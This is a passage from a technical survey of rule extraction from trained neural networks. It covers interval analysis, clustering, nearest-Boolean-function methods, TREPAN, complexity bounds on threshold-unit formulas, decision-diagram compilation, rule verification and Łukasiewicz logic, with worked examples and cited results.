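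Thrun also recovered the compact, correct rules for the MONKS problems from published network weights. Each check requires many runs of linear programming, but Thrun reports reasonable computing times even for larger networks. The method uses all the weights but never assigns a formula to a hidden unit. It therefore avoids the intermediate-value problem, but it also doesn't explain what any hidden unit does.

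### A few values per unit

An extractor can also keep the hidden units and allow them more than two values. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu (1995) trained a network with a penalty on large weights, which shrank unimportant connections, and removed those connections as long as the network stayed accurate. They then divided the activations of each remaining hidden unit into a few groups. They wrote rules that predict the output from the groups and rules that predict the groups from the inputs. Substituting the second set of rules into the first gives rules from inputs to output, much as substitution removed the intermediate neurons of McCulloch and Pitts.

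For example, suppose the activations of h₁ and h₂ cluster around 0.1, 0.7 and 1. The unit that comes on when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.5 then has nine possible input combinations instead of four. It comes on for three of them, (0.7, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 1), so one activation must be about 1 and the other at least about 0.7. The combination (0.7, 0.7), which a translation into AND gets wrong, now has its own row, in which the unit is off.

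Dividing a hidden unit's activations into groups requires one proposition per group instead of a single "h₁ is on", and each proposition must be described in terms of the inputs. Pruning comes first because it reduces the number of inputs. A hidden unit with three binary inputs has at most eight different activations, so an extractor can list them all, but a unit with 20 can have more than a million. Combining groups across units also produces large numbers. Ten hidden units with three groups each have 59,049 combinations, although many may never occur.

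Grouping is exact only if the differences within a group never change an answer. An activation of 0.78 may fall into the group around 0.7, but two activations of 0.78 add up to 1.56 rather than 1.4 and switch the unit on. An extractor can check whether replacing activations by group values changes any answers on the training examples, but the replacement may still change the answer for a new input. Setiono and Liu found that their rules preserved the high accuracy of the networks and were comparable with rules from decision trees in accuracy, number of rules and conditions per rule.

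### The nearest Boolean function

Tsukimoto (1997), in *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks*, kept two values per unit and looked for the Boolean function closest to each unit. The method requires no pruning or special training. It applies to any network with a monotone activation function, meaning one that never falls as the weighted sum rises. This includes recurrent networks, which contain loops.

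Closeness here means Euclidean distance. Let f(x) be the unit's output for a row x of the truth table and g(x) the value of a Boolean function, which is 0 or 1. The distance between them is

√ Σ (f(x) − g(x))²,

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ rows. Every row contributes separately, so the best g has the value 1 wherever f(x) is at least 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. A sigmoid reaches 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum plus bias reaches 0. The nearest Boolean function is therefore the one that a threshold unit with the same weights computes.

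The table compares two sigmoid units. Unit A has two weights of 4 and a threshold of 6, and unit B has two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | Unit A | Unit B | Nearest Boolean value for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Distance | | 0.21 | 0.68 | |

With two inputs, the distance to the nearest function can never exceed 1. Both units become "x₁ AND x₂", although B is more than three times as far from that function as A is. The formula does not show this difference, but it matters in the next layer. A later unit that comes on only when the outputs of two units like B add up to more than 1.5 will never come on, because their sum is at most 1.24. The combined formula would still be true whenever all four inputs are.

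Rounding row by row takes 2ⁿ steps. Tsukimoto avoided the table by testing whole terms (ANDs of literals) with the same worst-case arithmetic as the SUBSET search. If the weighted sum plus bias is at least 0 even in the worst case the term allows, the unit's output is at least 0.5 in every row the term covers, so the term belongs in the DNF.

Each test is quick, but n variables give 3ⁿ possible terms, because each variable can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent. Tsukimoto's algorithm runs in polynomial time because it tests short terms first and stops at a fixed length. With 20 inputs and at most three literals per term, there are 9,920 terms to test, compared with about 3.5 billion without a limit.

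Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, point out the difficulty of choosing the limit. As with SUBSET, too low a limit can leave the algorithm without a formula, and too high a limit can make the search too slow. The result of an unlimited search can also be longer than necessary. They give the example of a threshold unit that comes on when

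0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.1x₄ + 0.1x₅ + 0.1x₆ ≥ 1.

Tsukimoto's algorithm finds four terms, each containing x₁, x₂ and one of the other variables. Liu and colleagues start with the largest weight. Without x₁ the sum cannot exceed 0.8, which is too low, so x₁ is necessary. The other inputs must then add 0.5. Without x₂ they add at most 0.4, so x₂ is also necessary. Any one of the remaining inputs adds the last 0.1. The result is x₁ AND x₂ AND (x₃ OR x₄ OR x₅ OR x₆), a read-once formula. This shortcut works only when, at every step, the input with the largest remaining weight is either necessary or sufficient by itself. For other units, Liu and colleagues check for an M-of-N rule. If that fails, they split the problem into the cases "x₁ true" and "x₁ false", which can produce a long formula.

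Tsukimoto tested the 1997 algorithm on voting records and mushroom data, and reported that the extracted propositions were understandable and accurate. Iris flower measurements are continuous, so for those Tsukimoto extended the method to "continuous Boolean functions", in which a variable can also stand for a quantity that grows or shrinks in proportion to an input. Later researchers translated clipped units exactly, using logics that also have values between 0 and 1.

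### Soundness and completeness

Extraction is sound if the extracted rules are true of the network, which Fu had proved for one algorithm. It is complete if the rules account for every conclusion the network reaches. Thrun's proven rules for the robot arm are sound but incomplete, since even 10,000 of them left 15.6 percent of the configurations uncovered. Tsukimoto's formulas for single sigmoid units are sound for inputs of 0 and 1. They are also complete if the terms can be long enough, but substitution can destroy both properties.

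Extraction from a whole network can be sound and complete if it tries every input. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler call this full exploration in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*. They count activations above a fixed threshold as true and read the rules off the network's truth table. The rules are exact, but a network with n inputs can produce 2ⁿ of them for each output, and Lehmann and colleagues found that they were usually as hard to understand as the network.

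D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, reduced this search by ordering the inputs. In a network whose weights are all positive, for example, an additional 1 in the input can only raise the sums, so if (1, 1, 0) switches the output on, (1, 1, 1) does too, and if (1, 0, 0) leaves it off, so does (0, 0, 0). One query can therefore settle many inputs, and rules for the smallest inputs that switch the output on cover all the larger ones. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues proved that this kind of extraction is sound and complete for networks they call regular, a class that depends on the structure of the weights.

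Not every network has such an order. In the network for XOR, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 switches the output on if x₂ is 0 and off if x₂ is 1. Each hidden unit, taken alone, does have an order. For example, raising x₁ or lowering x₂ can never lower the first hidden unit's activation. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues showed that non-regular networks always contain regular parts, applied their method to those parts, and combined the resulting rules. Their extraction is pedagogical for regular networks and decompositional for all others. The combination is still sound, but they wrote in an earlier report, from 1998, that they had to give up completeness.

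Intermediate values can force an extractor to choose between rules that are always correct and rules that cover every case. Suppose a unit comes on when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.5, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two hidden units. If the extractor counts a hidden unit as on when its output is at least 0.5, the rule "if h₁ and h₂ are on, the unit is on" can fail, because the two outputs may add up to only 1. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes the rule sound, but it then misses cases such as two outputs of 0.78, which also switch the unit on. The extractor can cover such cases only by distinguishing more values than on and off.

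D'Avila Garcez and colleagues reached very high fidelity in their experiments on textbook examples and real applications. A sound method can therefore leave out little of what a network does in practice, even if it could theoretically leave out much more.

This conflict does not arise for threshold units. In *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks*, Mayer-Eichberger (2006) objected that the guarantees of D'Avila Garcez and colleagues do not hold for arbitrary weights, and designed a unit-by-unit method for threshold networks that is meant to be sound and complete. For each unit, the algorithm finds the smallest sets of inputs that force it to fire, called coalitions, and the smallest sets that prevent it from firing. Substitution requires both, because the algorithm inserts an earlier unit's coalitions where a later unit needs it to be on, and the sets that prevent firing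 where the later unit needs it to be off. Removing redundant sets after each step is better than waiting until the end, because the formulas would grow in the meantime.

Even sound and complete rules are not always unique. In Mayer-Eichberger's example network, the output is on unless the inputs a, b and c are all true or all false. Full exploration gives six rules, but three are enough: "b and not a", "c and not b", "a and not c". Reversing all the negations gives three others that also work: "a and not b", "b and not c", "c and not a". Lehmann and colleagues proved that if a network's behavior can be described without negation, there is exactly one list of negation-free rules with nothing redundant in it, which is also the shortest such list. With negation, there may be several lists with nothing redundant in them.

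### When no single unit means anything

All the unit-by-unit methods assume that a hidden unit is worth describing. Thrun disputed this because a network with a distributed representation spreads information over many units, and a single unit typically does not stand for a clear logical concept. Thrun also argued that designing networks for easy extraction would exclude most existing networks and discourage distributed representations, which many researchers credited with helping networks handle new examples.

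Two hidden units are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose their outputs are h₁ = 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.4B and h₂ = 0.6 + 0.4A − 0.4B, where A and B are propositions. The next unit comes on when h₁ + h₂ is at least 1.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | on |

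The next unit computes A. Neither hidden unit represents A, since each can output 0.6 whether A is true or false, and A can be determined only from their sum. Rounding at 0.5 turns h₁ into "A OR B" and h₂ into "A OR NOT B", and the next unit acts as an OR when its inputs are restricted to 0 and 1. The combined formula is always true and has a fidelity of only 50 percent. Research on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, later strengthened this argument.

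Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), avoided the hidden units altogether. They criticized the algorithms of Saito and Nakano, Fu, and Gallant for assuming that a threshold unit can accurately replace each hidden unit, and for producing rule sets typically far too complex to understand. Thrun's method was general but did not search for a concise set of rules. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, treats extraction as a learning problem in which the network supplies the class of any example.

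TREPAN first labels the training examples with the classes the network assigns them, correct or not. It then builds a decision tree, a series of questions about an input that ends in a class. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples to work with further down the tree, so its lower questions are often poor. TREPAN therefore generates more examples and uses the network to classify them. Each new example must fit the answers that lead to the current node, and its values are otherwise drawn at random according to their frequencies in the training data. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

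The questions can be M-of-N rules. TREPAN builds each rule by starting with the best single condition and adding others one by one, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. It next extends the node with the highest score, which is the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A node that 10 percent of inputs reach, with disagreement on half of them, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it before a node that 40 percent reach with disagreement on a tenth of them, which scores 0.04. A branch ends when the sampled examples make it very likely that almost all inputs there belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik also limited the trees to 15 questions.

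They compared TREPAN with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, which learns trees with M-of-N tests directly from the data. All the figures are for examples not used to train the networks.

| Problem | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
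| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the others on all four problems, and significantly so on all but promoters. Since ID2-of-3's trees use the same kind of questions, the advantage must come largely from the network's answers. TREPAN's trees were also small. For protein-coding DNA, they had ten questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

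The figures also show how often a tree repeated its network's mistakes. Each problem has two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On heart disease the network was wrong in 15.5 percent of cases and the tree in 18.2 percent, but they disagreed in only 5.9 percent. Both must therefore have been wrong in about 13.9 percent, so the tree reproduced roughly nine in ten of the network's mistakes. For promoters the same calculation gives only four in ten. The heart disease tree is therefore a much more reliable guide to its network's errors than the promoter tree.

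TREPAN estimates its results from samples, so they prove nothing about inputs it did not try. Because it draws each feature's value separately, it may also generate combinations that never occur in reality and use queries to imitate the network on them.

Liu and colleagues note that a tree may not reflect what each neuron does, so supporters of the decompositional approach can also reply that it cannot show which unit is responsible for an error. A distributed representation also does not rule out an exact translation. In the example with A and B, each hidden unit has only three possible outputs, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If an extractor gives each output its own proposition, as in Setiono and Liu's method, the rule for the next unit is "h₁ is 0.6 and h₂ is 1, or h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.6". Substituting the inputs turns this into "(A and not B) or (A and B)", which is A.

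The reply is weaker for large networks, which can have too many values and combinations of values to list. Thrun doubted that any technique, including validity interval analysis, would ever translate arbitrary networks both accurately and compactly, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description".

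## The cost of an exact Boolean translation, from 1996

A threshold unit with inputs of 0 and 1 always has an exact formula, but the formula's size depends heavily on the form it is allowed to take.

### Counting the rules

A unit that comes on when at least k of its m inputs are true needs one DNF rule for each set of k inputs, or C(m, k) rules in total. That is 3 rules when k = 2 and m = 3, 252 when k = 5 and m = 10, and 184,756 when k = 10 and m = 20.

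No DNF can use fewer than C(m, k) rules, even with negated variables. Suppose one rule covered two different inputs that each have exactly k true variables. The rule could only require variables that are true in both inputs, and there are fewer than k of those. The rule would therefore also hold when only those shared variables are true, but the unit is off in that case. So each of the C(m, k) inputs with exactly k true variables needs its own rule.

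Each rule has k conditions, which gives k · C(m, k) conditions in all. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) uses this number to measure how complex an M-of-N rule is. For a 10-of-20 rule, it is 1,847,560. The unit is off when at least 11 of the 20 inputs are false, and describing that is hardly shorter, since it takes 167,960 rules.

### Nesting

A DNF has only two levels of connectives. Formulas with more levels can be much shorter. "At least 2 of 4" takes six rules with 12 literals as a DNF, but eight literals are enough:

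((x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄)) OR ((x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₄)).

The method is to number the inputs in binary, here 00, 01, 10 and 11, so that any two inputs differ in at least one digit. The formula is true if, for at least one digit, some input with a 0 in that place and some input with a 1 there are both true. With 1,024 inputs there are ten digits, and each input appears once per digit, so "at least 2 of 1,024" takes 10,240 literals. The equivalent DNF has 523,776 rules with two literals each.

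The hardest case for a DNF is the majority function, where k is about half of m. Leslie Valiant proved in 1984 that majority has a formula of polynomial length, meaning its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. *Multiparty Karchmer-Wigderson Games and Threshold Circuits* (2020) recounts that the proof uses probability and does not produce the formula. Several authors noticed that the proof also works with formulas built only from three-input majorities.

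If 51 of 101 inputs are true, an input picked at random is true with probability 51/101, or about 0.505, so it matches the majority only slightly more often than a coin flip would. If three independent guesses are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is slightly above one half, taking the majority makes the excess over one half about 1.5 times as large. Each majority in a further layer takes its three inputs from separate copies of the layer below.

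| Layers of majorities | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 |
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 13 | 0.009 |
| 15 | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 18 | about 10⁻⁵¹ |

There are 2¹⁰¹ possible inputs, about 2.5 · 10³⁰. After 18 layers, the error probabilities for all these inputs add up to far less than 1, so some choice of variables must give a formula that is right on every input.

That formula has 3¹⁸ places for variables, about 390 million. Its polynomial length makes it far shorter than the DNF, which has about 2 · 10²⁹ rules, but it is still too long for anyone to read. Khrapchenko proved a classical lower bound on the length: any AND, OR and NOT formula for the majority of 2l + 1 inputs has at least (l + 1)² literals, which is 2,601 for 101 inputs. *A Stronger LP Bound for Formula Size Lower Bounds via Clique Constraints* (2009) slightly improves this bound.

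The saving also requires nesting AND and OR with no fixed limit on depth. *Separation of AC⁰[⊕] Formulas and Circuits* (2017) cites a theorem of Johan Håstad that a circuit with only d levels of AND and OR must have size exponential in n^(1/(d − 1)) to compute majority. Going from two levels to three thus replaces n by its square root in the exponent, but no fixed number of levels makes the growth polynomial.

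### Reusing intermediate results

A formula has to write out a subformula again wherever it needs it. A circuit computes it once and uses the result several times. For "at least k of m", let T(i, j) mean "at least j of the first i inputs are true". Then

T(i, j) = T(i − 1, j) OR (xᵢ AND T(i − 1, j − 1)).

Either the earlier inputs are already enough, or they are one short and xᵢ is true. Only k(m − k + 1) of these statements are needed.

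| Condition | Rules in the DNF | Statements T(i, j) in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 of 10 | 252 | 30 |
| 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 110 |
| 25 of 50 | about 1.3 · 10¹⁴ | 650 |

Larger units allow further savings. *Multiparty Karchmer-Wigderson Games and Threshold Circuits* mentions an explicit construction whose circuits for majority grow only as n log n. Hoory, Magen and Pitassi showed that Valiant's random construction also shrinks when later gates share earlier ones. *Towards Simpler Sorting Networks and Monotone Circuits for Majority* (2023) reduces the randomness Valiant's construction needs by using three random hash functions to select the inputs to each layer's gates, instead of selecting every input independently.

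Replacing each T(i, j) with its definition until only inputs remain undoes the reuse and turns the 110 statements for 10 of 20 into a formula with 352,715 literals. The same happens in decompositional extraction whenever several later units take input from the same hidden unit, because its formula is repeated in each of theirs. A network is already a compact circuit, and keeping names for its hidden units preserves that compactness.

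### Unequal weights

*Addition is exponentially harder than counting for shallow monotone circuits* (2015) points out that a unit with integer weights can be turned into an unweighted one, which only counts, by repeating each input as often as its weight requires. Multiplying the weights and threshold by 10 turns the unit from Rojas with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 and threshold 0.7 into "at least 7 of 9", with two copies of x₁, four of x₂ and three of x₃. The number of copies is the sum of the absolute integer weights, so small weights need few copies.

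Some threshold functions need weights that grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a unit might take two 20-bit numbers as input and turn on when their sum is at least 2²⁰. The bits of each number have weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288, so the repetition trick would need more than two million copies.

Such units still have polynomial-length formulas of AND, OR and NOT. According to *Computing Majority by Constant Depth Majority Circuits with Low Fan-in Gates* (2016), Siu and Bruck proved that a polynomial-size circuit with three layers of majority gates can compute any threshold function, whatever its weights. Each majority gate has a formula whose depth grows logarithmically with its number of inputs. Stacking three of these formulas keeps the depth logarithmic, and a formula of logarithmic depth has polynomial length.

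Restrictions on the form make the size exponential here too. Hofmeister proved that two layers of majority gates without negation need exponential size to compute the unit that adds two binary numbers.

### Golea's hardness results

A short formula may exist and still be hard to find. Golea (1996), in *On the Complexity of Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Network Querying*, proved that three problems are NP-hard in the worst case:

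- finding the shortest DNF for a trained feedforward network;
- finding the best rule with a single AND of literals for one unit of a trained network;
- finding the best M-of-N rule for one unit.

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of values makes a given formula true. No known algorithm for satisfiability is fast on every formula.

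The shortest DNF of a network is hard to find because any method that could always find it quickly could also solve satisfiability quickly. A network with one OR unit per clause and an AND unit at the output can compute any formula that is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of literals. If no combination of values makes the formula true, the network is always off and its shortest DNF is "false".

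A single threshold unit does not have this problem, because its shortest DNF consists of every minimal set of literals that forces the unit on. Finding these sets takes a long time only when there are many of them.

The results for single units concern the best rule, meaning the one that matches the unit most often. It is easy to find the shortest rule that is never wrong when it applies, by adding literals from the largest weight to the smallest until even the worst case reaches the threshold. But a rule that is sometimes wrong can match the unit more often. For the majority of five inputs, "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" is never wrong when it applies and agrees with the unit on 20 of the 32 inputs, while "x₁ and x₂" wrongly turns on for one input but agrees on 22.

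Trying every input first would not remove the difficulty. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, give a simpler proof that deciding whether a function has a DNF with at most k terms is NP-complete even when the whole truth table is available. Zhou notes that Golea found that learning rules directly from data, without using the network, is also NP-hard in many cases.

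### A search tree for one unit

These are worst-case results, so a careful search may still do well on typical units. A complete SUBSET search is exact, but Towell and Shavlik found that it has too many combinations to check in practice. In *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks* (2007), Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger improved the search for coalitions, the sets of inputs that force a unit on.

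Their units take inputs of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The method, called COOP, first makes all weights positive by replacing each input that has a negative weight with its negation. It then arranges the sets of inputs in a tree. The root is the empty set, and each branch adds inputs in order of decreasing weight, so every set appears exactly once. The algorithm goes down the leftmost branch first and calculates the lowest sum that each set allows. Two rules let it skip parts of the tree:

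1. If a set forces the unit on, skip all larger sets below it, because they do so too.
2. If neither a set nor anything below it forces the unit on, skip its remaining siblings to the right, because they use smaller weights.

In one example, unit G has weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 on inputs F, E, D and C, and a threshold of 4.

| Inputs known to be true | Lowest possible sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11 | continue |
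| F | −1 | continue |
| F, E | 5 | coalition, skip larger sets |
| F, D | 3 | continue |
| F, D, C | 5 | coalition |
| F, C | 1 | not enough |
| E | −5 | continue |
| E, D | −1 | continue |
| E, D, C | 1 | not enough, skip everything else |

The search visits nine of the 16 sets. In the last row, E, D and C together are not enough, so no set without F can be enough. The algorithm therefore never tries D or C as starting points. The unit computes (E AND F) OR (C AND D AND F).

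A mirrored search finds oppositions, which is what Bader and colleagues call the sets that force a unit off. Substitution then works as in Mayer-Eichberger's earlier method. In the example network, F is always on, C is A OR B, D is B AND NOT A, and E is A AND NOT B. Inserting these into the formula for G gives (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A), which is XOR. Bader and colleagues state that the method is sound and complete for any loop-free network of threshold units.

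They tested the search on randomly generated units with up to 20 inputs. Because their program was a preliminary Prolog version, they measured the number of sets visited rather than the running time. The search visited only a small fraction of the tree, but the number of visits still seemed to grow exponentially, as it must when the number of coalitions does. For example, a unit with 20 equal weights and a threshold of 0 has 184,756 coalitions.

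A fairer measure is the number of visits per coalition found. For the basic algorithm, this number rose with the number of inputs. For an improved version, which stores how large the sum must be for a branch to be worth entering and detects equivalent branches, it levelled off at about four. Most of the improved version's remaining work is therefore due to the length of the answer.

Bader and colleagues also trained networks with 17 inputs and one or two hidden units on the MONKS problems. The units were sigmoid-shaped, so the researchers repeatedly doubled the weights during training until the outputs were close to −1 or 1. The extracted rules were correct for all three problems. For the problem of deciding whether exactly two of six conditions hold, COOP produced the full list of 15 rules. The networks were trained on every available example, so the experiment tested the extraction, not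 what networks learn from limited data.

### Compiling units into decision diagrams

Any method that lists coalitions produces a DNF, which can be very long. A binary decision diagram avoids this by reusing intermediate results. It is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, always in the same order, in which different paths may lead to the same question. Around 2019 and 2020, Adnan Darwiche, Weijia Shi, Andy Shih and Arthur Choi developed ways to compile networks of threshold units into such diagrams and related circuits.

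Compiling a single unit involves reading its inputs one by one and tracking their weighted sum. Two paths that cover the same inputs and reach the same sum can merge, since the rest of the calculation is identical. The diagram for the unit that comes on when 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3 has five decision nodes.

| Question | Sum so far | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. x₁? | 0 | go to 2 | go to 3 |
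| 2. x₂? | 0 | off | go to 4 |
| 3. x₂? | 2 | go to 4 | on |
| 4. x₃? | 2 | go to 5 | on |
| 5. x₄? | 2 | off | on |

The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) for x₁ and x₂ both lead to question 4. For a unit with equal weights, the sum is a count of the inputs that are 1. The diagram for 10 of 20 has 110 questions, the same as the number of statements T(i, j).

Small integer weights keep the diagram small because they allow few different sums. A unit with 20 inputs and integer weights between −5 and 5 can reach at most 101 different sums at each step, so 2,020 questions are enough. If the weights have decimals, multiplying by a power of ten makes them integers, but each additional decimal place makes this bound about ten times as large. Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi's algorithm for a single unit is therefore pseudo-polynomial, which means its running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the weights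 but not in their number of digits.

With large weights, almost every path may have its own sum, and the size of the diagram can then depend heavily on the order of the questions. For the unit that adds two 20-digit numbers, a diagram that reads all of the first number before the second must distinguish more than a million cases halfway through. A diagram that reads the two numbers together, starting with the highest digits, needs only 59 questions. At each place, the answer is "on" if both digits are 1 and "off" if both are 0. Otherwise, the diagram moves to the next place.

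For some threshold functions, no order of the inputs keeps the diagram small. A fast general algorithm for building the diagram is also unlikely, because a diagram makes it easy to count the inputs that turn the unit on. In the table, working back from the last question, question 5 leads to "on" for half of the remaining inputs, question 4 for three quarters, questions 2 and 3 for three eighths and seven eighths, and question 1 for five eighths, which is 10 of the 16 inputs. For arbitrary weights, this means counting how many selections from a list of numbers reach a given total, which is at least as hard as satisfiability.

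A network can have a large diagram even if each of its units has a small one. The network of OR units and one AND unit that represents a satisfiability problem has only weights of −1 and 1. It is still hard to compile, because the finished diagram would show at once whether any input turns the network on. The work can grow whenever the compiler combines the diagrams of two units.

Once the diagram exists, many hard questions become easy to answer. A user can count the input combinations that give each answer. Two networks compute the same function if and only if their fully merged diagrams, with the inputs in the same order, are identical. The smallest number of inputs that must change to change the answer is the length of a shortest path. Shi and colleagues used this number to compare two networks trained on the same handwritten digits. They found that both were very accurate but differed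 greatly in how many pixels had to change to change their answers.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that some of these questions are NP-hard when only the network is available. One is to find the smallest set of 1s in a positive input that keeps the output positive when the other 1s are changed to 0. The proof takes any formula α, adds one extra input, and builds a classifier that is positive when α is true or all inputs are 1. The all-1s input is therefore positive, and a positive input with fewer 1s exists exactly when α is satisfiable. With a diagram, finding this smallest set is another shortest-path problem.

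### Checking a proposed rule

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) examines how to check rules that have already been extracted. The rules have the form "if the input satisfies φ, then the output satisfies ψ". In a propositional rule, φ and ψ combine intervals for single values, such as "x₁ is between 1 and 2". Oblique rules and the conditions of M-of-N rules may also use weighted sums.

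Wurm proves that deciding whether such a rule holds is co-NP-complete, both for ReLU networks and for networks of threshold units with weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. This makes it one of the hardest problems in co-NP, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Here, the proof is an input on which the rule fails, but there may be no short proof that a rule holds.

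The proof for ReLU networks turns a satisfiability problem with three literals per clause into a network and a rule. The network has one input for each variable, and each input can take any value from 0 to 1. The construction can use the clipped function σ because ReLU units can compute it.

1. For each variable xᵢ, one unit computes σ(2xᵢ − 1) for the literal xᵢ and another computes σ(1 − 2xᵢ) for its negation. If xᵢ is 1, they output 1 and 0. If xᵢ is 0.75, they output 0.5 and 0. They are never both above 0.
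2. For each clause, a unit adds its three literals and applies σ. It can reach 1 only if at least one literal is above 0.
3. With q clauses, the output unit computes max(0, c₁ + … + c_q − (q − 1)). It reaches 1 only if every clause unit does.

The rule is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1". If some combination of truth values satisfies all the clauses, entering it as 0s and 1s gives an output of 1 and the rule fails. Conversely, suppose some input gives an output of 1, possibly from fractional values such as 0.75. Then every clause has a literal above 0. Making all those literals true satisfies every clause without conflict, because a literal and its negation are never both above 0. The rule therefore holds exactly when the clauses cannot all be true.

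For threshold networks, Wurm uses a shorter argument, in which the rule's condition is a formula F and its conclusion is impossible. Whatever the network computes, the rule holds only if F is never true. This argument doesn't cover rules with short conditions, but they are no easier to check. A threshold network can compute F itself, and checking the rule "the output is always off" for that network is as hard as refuting F.

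Many practical checks remain feasible. For one threshold unit and an AND of literals, the worst-case sum immediately shows whether the rule holds. If a rule for a threshold network fixes all but 20 inputs, a computer can try the remaining cases, of which there are about a million. For ReLU networks, Wurm's proof that the problem is in co-NP also suggests a method. Once we fix which ReLU units are active, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine whether a counterexample exists. If a rule's condition leaves only ten units undecided, there are at most 1,024 patterns to check. Testing can also disprove a bad rule in much less time than it would take to prove a good one.

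Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although Thrun had done this for sigmoid networks in 1995, using validity interval analysis. Wurm's results concern methods that always reach the right decision, and Thrun's method does not always do so.

Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network satisfies all of them, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that it allows at most one output for every input. Both questions are co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules.

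For a ReLU network with numerical outputs, a finite set of such rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the network computes a constant. Otherwise, the output changes steadily across some small region where each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the network's values slightly within that region produces a different function that still satisfies every rule, because its outputs there all occurred there before. This kind of shift is impossible in a threshold network with 0/1 inputs, whose truth table is a finite set of rules that determines it completely.

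## Neurons as connectives of a many-valued logic, from 1998

A truth table for ordinary logic has no row for an input of 0.6. An extractor can round such values or divide them into groups, but either step can change the network's answers. In the late 1990s, researchers instead used a many-valued logic, whose truth values include every number from 0 to 1, the same range as the outputs of a clipped unit.

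### Łukasiewicz logic

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz defined a logic with three truth values in the 1920s. In 1930, he and Alfred Tarski extended it to infinitely many, as *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) recounts. In this version, 0 means completely false, 1 means completely true, and numbers in between mean partly true. As in ordinary logic, the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts.

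| Connective | Definition | x = 0.7, y = 0.2 | x = 0.7, y = 0.6 | x = y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT, written ¬x | 1 − x | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| OR, written x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| AND, written x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "If x, then y", written x → y | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

If x and y are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary connectives. The sum x + y is then 0, 1 or 2, so ⊕ gives 1 when at least one statement is true and ⊙ gives 1 only when both are. The implication is false only if x is 1 and y is 0.

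For values in between, the results can be surprising. If two statements are each half true, their AND is completely false and their OR is completely true. AND adds up how far each statement falls short of full truth. Statements with values 0.9 and 0.8 fall short by 0.1 and 0.2, so their AND falls short by 0.3 and has the value 0.7. Two half-true statements fall short by 1 in total, so their AND has the value 0.

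The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* describes a practical meaning that the mathematician Robin Giles gave these numbers in the 1970s. Giles treated asserting a statement as making a bet and set the statement's truth value to 1 minus the risk of the bet. Someone who makes two bets with a risk of 0.5 each has a total risk of 1, which corresponds to a truth value of 0.

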